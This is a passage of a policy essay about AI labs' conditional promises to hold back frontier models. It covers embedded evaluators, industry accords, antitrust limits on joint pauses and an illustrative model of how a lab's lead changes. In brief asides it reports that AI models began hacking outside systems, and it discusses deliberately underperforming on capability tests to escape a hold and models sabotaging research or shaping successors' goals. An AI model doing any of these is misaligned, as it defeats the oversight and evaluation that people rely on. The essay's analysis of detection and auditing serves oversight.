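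Such employees can make it harder to end a hold early, since they can refuse to work on a launch, resign or talk to reporters. But the sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to speak to a journalist, so the article can't show how common the fear is. They also mostly fear release. One idea under discussion is to keep the best models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for particular fields. That could make a temporary release hold permanent and leave the developer with its research advantage. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

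Staff warnings don't always work. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day it went public. A departure like this embarrasses the company but also leaves it with one fewer internal critic.

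Recruits may have more influence. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". If so, a developer that broke a well-known promise would lose some of its appeal to recruits. But this is Amodei's own account of a strategy he has long defended. He says customers have a similar effect only "sometimes". In September, customers were complaining about Anthropic's strict filters and spending heavily on OpenAI's new model, so they seem more likely to punish a developer for holding back a model than for breaking a promise to do so.

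### What evaluators inside a company can see

People can punish a breach only if they find out about it, and embedded evaluators could make one easier to detect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove sensitive details before publication. METR may disclose any such removal and whether its findings depend on the missing evidence.

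This access is enough to check many kinds of hold. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the records METR saw for its study of research speed included data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as forecasts for a future model. Evaluators with such records could probably tell whether a large training run had started, because it would use so many chips. They could also ask staff whether they had used a new model for research during its 14-day wait. Small experiments would be harder to police, because a company runs so many and can describe almost any of them as safety work.

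A lead is much harder to confirm, because evaluators would need similar access to the leader's main rivals, including foreign ones, and would still have to choose which tests to trust. They might then publish only whether the lead exceeded a stated number of months. That would reveal far less than the details Anthropic usually redacts, but a company in a close race might still object.

Gyges is much more sceptical, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike those banks, Anthropic can make its evaluators leave.

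This is a good objection to relying on METR to stop Anthropic from doing something, but it matters less if METR's job is to warn others. If Anthropic suddenly ended METR's access, rivals would have good reason to suspect that a hold was over. In the reputation example, raising the chance of discovery from 50% to 100% halves the loss needed to deter a breach, even though the evaluators can't punish anyone.

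Evaluators may already have had some of this influence. METR published its review of Anthropic's research threshold five days before Anthropic declared, in a revised filing, that it had met the threshold. Anthropic had its own reasons to revise the filing, so the order of events doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind. But a company can less easily delay reaching its own conclusion when it knows that an informed outsider will publish one.

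### Replacing one company's condition with a shared one

Even a credible promise from Anthropic would bind only Anthropic. Several proposals would have developers wait together, so that a company could slow down without first having a large lead.

The vaguest comes from the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wanted the American government to back joint work between countries on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Some critics asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government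 to Slow It Down* (2026). The signatories' answer was "intense competitive pressure", which is also why Anthropic made its promise conditional.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. It suggests that starting with American regulation may be easier than waiting for an international agreement.

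Amodei's November essay outlines such a law, with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next.

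If a new model makes research 25% faster, a 90-day wait sets its developer's research back 18 days. A company that waited alone would lose 18 days to its rivals with every generation of models. If every company waited, and each had as much to gain from its new model, none would lose ground to another. Anthropic could then wait 90 days, more than six times as long as its 14-day trial, without hurting its competitive position.

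The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks for much less. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. It calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
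- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Amodei called it "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. None of the four layers requires a company to wait for anything, but if every signatory gave outside auditors real access, the auditors could supply the evidence about rivals that Anthropic's clause now lacks.

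### Regulatory capture, China and antitrust

Sacks is less friendly to Amodei's proposals, and in August Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. The worry is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. According to Lawfare, he has pointed out that provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare adds that startups dispute whether this spares them.

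Exempting startups doesn't answer a large follower's complaint that a common wait tends to preserve the existing order, which suits the leader. A follower would prefer that only the leader waited. Lawmakers could apply the wait only above a fixed level of capability, so that followers below it could keep working and some would catch up while the leader waited. A leader that supported this version would be more convincing than one that wanted every developer to stop where it was.

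Foreign rivals are a more serious problem, because an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. But they wouldn't necessarily take the lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If American developers lost 18 days per generation, they could go through 11 generations of 90-day waits before losing that much time. If each new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 45 days per wait and could go through only four. This assumes that Chinese developers advance as fast as American ones would have without the waits.

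Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls and talks with China. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An American speed limit would therefore probably also have an exit condition, and the United States would have to judge its lead over China much as Anthropic now judges its lead over OpenAI.

Companies could try to agree on a pause without waiting for Congress. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why Anthropic's lawyers might object. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause looks like an agreement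 to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and selling products.

Safety might not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. AI companies could say that their product is different because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. But they might spend years in court, and could owe triple damages if they lost.

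A company that pauses alone runs little antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement. Contracts with a common auditor that would order pauses when models failed its tests are riskier, because one company's failed test could stop another's work, but they are easier to defend than a direct agreement. Felstead notes that commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make a joint pause effective, but would also help prove that an agreement existed. A promise to pause alone is therefore the safest legally, but it is also the kind rivals can rely on least.

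Some cooperation carries less risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, and how antitrust policy could allow them. For a pause, Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring it, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Regulators could also publish guidelines on when they would weigh the benefits of an agreement to pause instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

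### What a rival could rely on

A rival planning next year's training runs needs to know what the leader can't do, or at least can't do without warning.

| Arrangement | Who could end it | What a rival could reasonably expect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lead clause | Anthropic's board | That Anthropic will publish any change, possibly on the day it takes effect |
| White House accord | Each company for itself | More auditing, but no waiting |
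| Evaluators inside one company | That company | Some warning that a hold has ended, if they may report it |
| Contracts with a common auditor | The companies, or a court | A joint pause, with a serious risk of lawsuits |
| A law with a common wait and inspections | Congress | A minimum wait for every American developer |

Only the last of these, the law, comes close to removing a developer's option to go back on its promise. Congress could repeal it, but only in public, and no developer could repeal it alone. Inspections matter as much as the wait itself because, without them, a company that secretly trained a model would gain more the longer its rivals waited.

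Anthropic could make its promise more reliable in the meantime. It could commit to giving three months' public notice before weakening or ending the lead clause, allow only the trust to shorten that period, and include the commitment in the framework that California enforces. Rivals would then know that the hold couldn't end suddenly.

A notice period also delays the leader's response if a follower releases first. A leader that needs a month to prepare a release would have a response lag of four months. In the preemption game without new generations, the follower would get 477 by releasing and 500 by holding, so it should still hold. But with a new generation of models every year, the follower starts to do better by releasing first at a lag of about a month and a half, so the leader could give only about two weeks' notice without giving the follower a reason to release.

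## Putting the estimates together: a worked case

The leader's speed, the follower's speed, leakage and effort all affect the lead, so a small model that combines them can show which matters most. The model here is made up for illustration. Nobody has measured its inputs, and its results are not forecasts.

Let *G* be the lead, where one month means the progress a follower normally makes by itself in a month. Let *v* be the leader's speed, *u* the follower's own speed, and *k* the share of the gap that leakage closes each month. The gap then changes each month by

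*v* − *u* − *kG*

Leakage depends on the gap because a follower that is far behind has more to learn from the leader than one that is close. Gan uses the same equation for a race between two countries.

The gap starts at four months, which is how far the best open-weight models trailed closed ones on average in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. The leader works 1.1 times as fast as the follower because it uses its unreleased model for research. Leakage closes 5% of the gap a month if the leader releases the model and 2% if it doesn't.

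These leakage rates are deliberately low, which makes the test harder for a release hold because there is less leakage for it to prevent. The earlier central estimates were that a follower six months behind saves 1.5 months with a release and 0.6 months without one, counting staff who change jobs in both cases. Those savings work out to leakage rates of about 12% and 4% a month.

### What a release hold does

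With a release, the follower makes 1.0 months of progress a month by itself and gains another 0.2 from leakage (5% of four months). Under a hold, leakage adds only 0.08, so the follower makes 0.12 months less progress each month. The leader advances by 1.1 either way, so at first the gap shrinks by 0.1 a month with a release and grows by 0.02 under a hold.

If nothing else changed, the gap would settle at (*v* − *u*)/*k*, where leakage exactly offsets the leader's extra speed. That is five months under a hold and two with a release. The gap would approach these levels slowly, closing half the remaining distance every 35 months under a hold and every 14 with a release. After six months, the gap would be 4.1 months under a hold and 3.5 with a release. After a year, it would be 4.2 and 3.1.

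The leader can keep a four-month lead and still lose the protection that lead was supposed to provide. Under the hold, the follower matches the leader's original model after 3.7 months, compared with 3.4 months if the leader had released it, although the leader has a better model by the time the hold case reaches that point. The hold therefore delays a second dangerous model by about ten days, or about 20 days at the higher leakage rates.

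### How much harder the follower would have to work

The hold backfires if it speeds up the follower's own work by more than the follower loses from reduced leakage. That loss equals the gap multiplied by the difference between the two leakage rates, which is 0.12 in the model.

Gan assumes that a developer has to quadruple its research computing to double its research speed. On that assumption, the follower needs 25% more research computing to speed up by 12%. If it already spends half its computing on research, it has to raise that share to 63%, mostly by moving chips from serving customers to research, since it can't build a data centre during a hold of a few months. At the higher leakage rates, the break-even response is 0.32, and a 32% increase in speed takes 74% more research computing.

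The follower's effort during a hold also has to be compared with what its effort would have been after a release. If news of the model convinces a follower that the goal is reachable, a release would have been at least as convincing, so that extra effort shouldn't be attributed to the hold. In Lee and Wilde's patent race model, a leader that works 50% faster raises its follower's effort by less than 10%, which would not be enough to make the hold backfire.

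*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) provides a little evidence from real models. It tests whether a developer's new model is stronger in a given capability when rivals were already strong there, after allowing for the developer's previous model. It finds no sign of this. The estimated effect is −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116. Developers did improve most where they lagged, but mainly because their own previous model was weak there. The study covers only public models, not models being held back, and its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate response to rivals.

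A hold can also fail because the leader gives up revenue and user data, which can slow its research. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes how both can add to a lead even without AI improving AI. If losing them slows the leader's research by more than 0.12, the leader ends up with a smaller lead than if it had released the model.

### What a development delay does

If the leader makes no progress, the gap shrinks by the follower's own progress plus leakage, or 1.08 months per month at first. It falls from four months to two in 1.9 months, and the follower catches up after 3.8 months. If the company considers a two-month lead too small to be significant, its delay triggers its exit condition in less than two months.

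That leaves time for little safety work. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a developer that puts all its computing into safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the monthly risk of catastrophe from a given model, so 1.9 months would cut that risk by a little over a third. The developer needs at least 17 months to get the final model's risk under a ceiling of around 1% a month. Gan fitted the numbers to other people's forecasts and stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

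Few real delays stop all of a company's work. If Anthropic had stopped all development for six weeks, starting from a four-month lead, its lead under the model would have fallen to 2.5 months. But Anthropic postponed only a pretraining run. Lifland estimates that this set the company back two or three days, which would shorten its lead by about a tenth of a month.

How long a full delay can last also depends on how much progress the follower makes on its own. Gan's model of a race between countries assumes that a follower six months behind gets about 80% of its progress from the leader. At constant speeds, the follower then makes about 0.2 months of progress a month by itself, and leakage closes about 13% of the gap each month. During a full delay, such a follower starting four months behind would take 3.4 months to halve the gap and almost ten to close it.

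The same assumption determines how far a leader can slow down without eventually losing its lead. The leader has to move at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example, it can give up no more than its extra 0.1 of speed. In Gan's full model, where the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, the leader could keep its lead while using less than 1% of its computing for capability research.

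In a related argument, the AI Futures Project favors slowing American developers because Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. This hardly matters in the example, where halving the gap slows the follower from 1.08 to 1.04, but the same change would slow Gan's follower by more than a third. OpenAI was able to erase Anthropic's public lead within days, which suggests that the closest American rivals are more like the follower in the example. Gan's version may suit a distant follower with few chips, but its 80% comes from forecasters' judgments about how quickly a follower would catch up, not from observation.

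### Which input decides the answer

The next table changes one input at a time. The last column assumes a full development delay, and the other two a release hold.

| Input changed | Effort response at which a hold backfires | Gap after a six-month hold | Months for a full delay to cut the gap to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Starting gap of 3 or 7 months | 0.09 or 0.21 | 3.2 or 6.8 | 1.0 or 4.6 |
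| Leader's speed of 1.0 or 1.25 | 0.12 | 3.5 or 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Follower's own speed of 0.9 or 1.1 | 0.12 | 4.7 or 3.5 | 2.1 or 1.7 |
| Leakage with a release of 3% or 12% | 0.04 or 0.40 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Leakage without a release of 0% or 4% | 0.20 or 0.04 | 4.6 or 3.7 | 2.0 or 1.8 |

Whether a release hold slows rivals depends mostly on how much they would have learned from the release. If that amount is 3% a month, a small increase in the follower's effort is enough to make the hold backfire, while at 12% the follower would need almost twice its research computing for that to happen.

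Whether the lead grows during a hold depends on how much faster the leader works than the follower. METR's estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic between 1.2 and 2.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. Against a follower with no AI tools, the lead after six months would be between 4.8 and 10 months. Real followers also use AI, so the lead over them would be smaller.

For a development delay, the starting gap matters most unless the follower depends on the leader as heavily as Gan assumes. The range in the table is realistic. According to Bogaart and colleagues, no model since GPT-4 has topped Epoch's index for much more than three months, while Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. A leader could therefore sustain a delay of about a month against its closest rivals, or four to five months if only Chinese developers counted as rivals.

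The model's weakest assumption is that the leader's speed stays constant, because the leader's advantage in research tools may grow as the gap widens. In some of RAND's simulations, diffusion wore down early leads, while in others modest leads compounded into extreme dominance.

The same thing can happen here. Suppose each month of lead adds 0.025 to the leader's speed, which gives the same 1.1 at four months. The lead still fades if leakage is 5%, but at 2% it grows without limit, though it would take more than 11 years to double. If each month of lead adds 0.0625, the lead grows even with a release. RAND also found that followers get much better returns from acting while the gap is small, so a follower that fears compounding has reason to respond early in a hold.

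### Six ways to write the promise

A developer could write its promise in several ways, and most of them can be combined.

| Wording | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A number for a significant lead | Outsiders can check when the hold should end | Companies argue about the measure and may manipulate it |
| A high level to start and a lower one to end | Measurement errors rarely end the hold | The leader resumes with less of its lead |
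| A finished model kept ready | A follower gains less by releasing first | Thieves have something to steal |
| A limit on internal use | The lead stops growing in secret | The leader gives up research speed |
| A public announcement | Rivals can respond with restraint of their own | About 0.06 months of extra leakage a month |
| Notice before the hold ends | Rivals don't have to fear a sudden restart | Up to about a month of lead for each month of notice |

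Anthropic's clause gives no number for a significant lead, so its executives can decide how long a full delay lasts after it has begun. But even a precise number leaves room for dispute. Anthropic wrote in July that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

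A leader that wants to escape a hold also has a reason to make its model look weaker than it is. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the relevant tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Both methods would require access to the inside of the company.

The gap should be measured in months, not test points, because the same gap in capability can take less time to close later. In Gan's scenario, both countries pause while their computing power keeps growing. If the follower secretly resumed at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up; after a year of pausing, it would need only 8.6, even though neither country's models had improved. For models still in training, Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.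 That could help a company decide whether it "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, even though loss is a poor way to compare rivals.

Measurement error is less likely to end a hold early if the lead that ends it is set below the lead that starts it. Suppose the true lead stays at three months during a six-month release hold, and the company measures it monthly with a typical error of one month. If the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one reading falls below two months, but only a 13% chance that any reading falls below one month. A company could therefore start a hold when its lead is three months and end it when the lead falls to one.

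A wide separation can also mean that the leader holds back only once. If a full delay ends with the lead at two months, a leader that resumes work at 1.1 and keeps its models internal needs nine months to rebuild a lead of 2.5 months, and more than four years to get back to four. If it releases its models, the lead settles at two months and never grows. Rivals could then assume that the clause will have no further effect.

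Keeping a finished model ready shortens the leader's response lag, which makes releasing first less attractive to a follower. But the follower matches the stored model after 3.7 months. To keep deterring rivals with a better model than theirs, the leader has to develop a replacement, so this wording suits a hold on release much better than a long delay in development.

A limit on internal use reduces the lead less than one might expect. If the leader uses only research tools as good as the follower's, its speed drops from 1.1 to 1.0. The gap then shrinks only through leakage and takes almost three years to fall from four months to two. Simulations by Gould and Bostock suggest that short waits reduce the lead much less.

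The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter legal rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if its training ended perhaps nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals, and the public would probably get models before the companies' own researchers did. If only the leader followed the rule, it could end up with worse tools than its follower. If those tools lowered its speed to 0.9, the gap would fall to two months in about a year.

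Such a rule is easier to check than a limit on risk, since an inspector only has to find out which model the researchers use. But in Gan's race between countries, a similar rule lowers the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe while raising the overall risk to the world, because the follower catches up when both are highly capable.

Announcing a hold helps if it persuades the follower to slow down by more than the extra leakage speeds it up. Leakage was estimated earlier at about 3.8% a month for an announced hold and 2.4% for a secret one, so the follower has to cut its speed by about 6% for the announcement to help. That would mean using about 12% less computing for research.

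The benefit would be much larger if rivals paused too. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme in which a developer that finds dangerous capabilities notifies the others, which pause related work as well. Everyone resumes only after reaching certain safety thresholds. If both companies in the example stopped, the gap would stay at four months, and neither would reach a competitive exit condition before finishing its safety work.

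How much of its lead the leader loses by giving notice depends on what it is withholding. If it has stopped development and gives three months' notice when its lead reaches two months, the follower is a month ahead by the time the leader restarts. With two weeks' notice, the leader restarts 1.5 months ahead. Under a release hold, the lead hardly changes during the notice period, and the earlier limit of about two weeks, set by the response lag, matters more.

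A leader that needs a year for safety work could hold back the release, keep its latest model ready, restrict its researchers to tools no better than the follower's, and end the hold if the lead falls below two months. The modeled lead after a year is still 3.1 months, or 2.5 at the higher leakage rate, so the company could finish the work without reaching its exit condition. But the follower would match the model the leader first held back in the fourth month. If the follower then released its own version, the public would face a similar danger while the leader still had eight months of safety work left.
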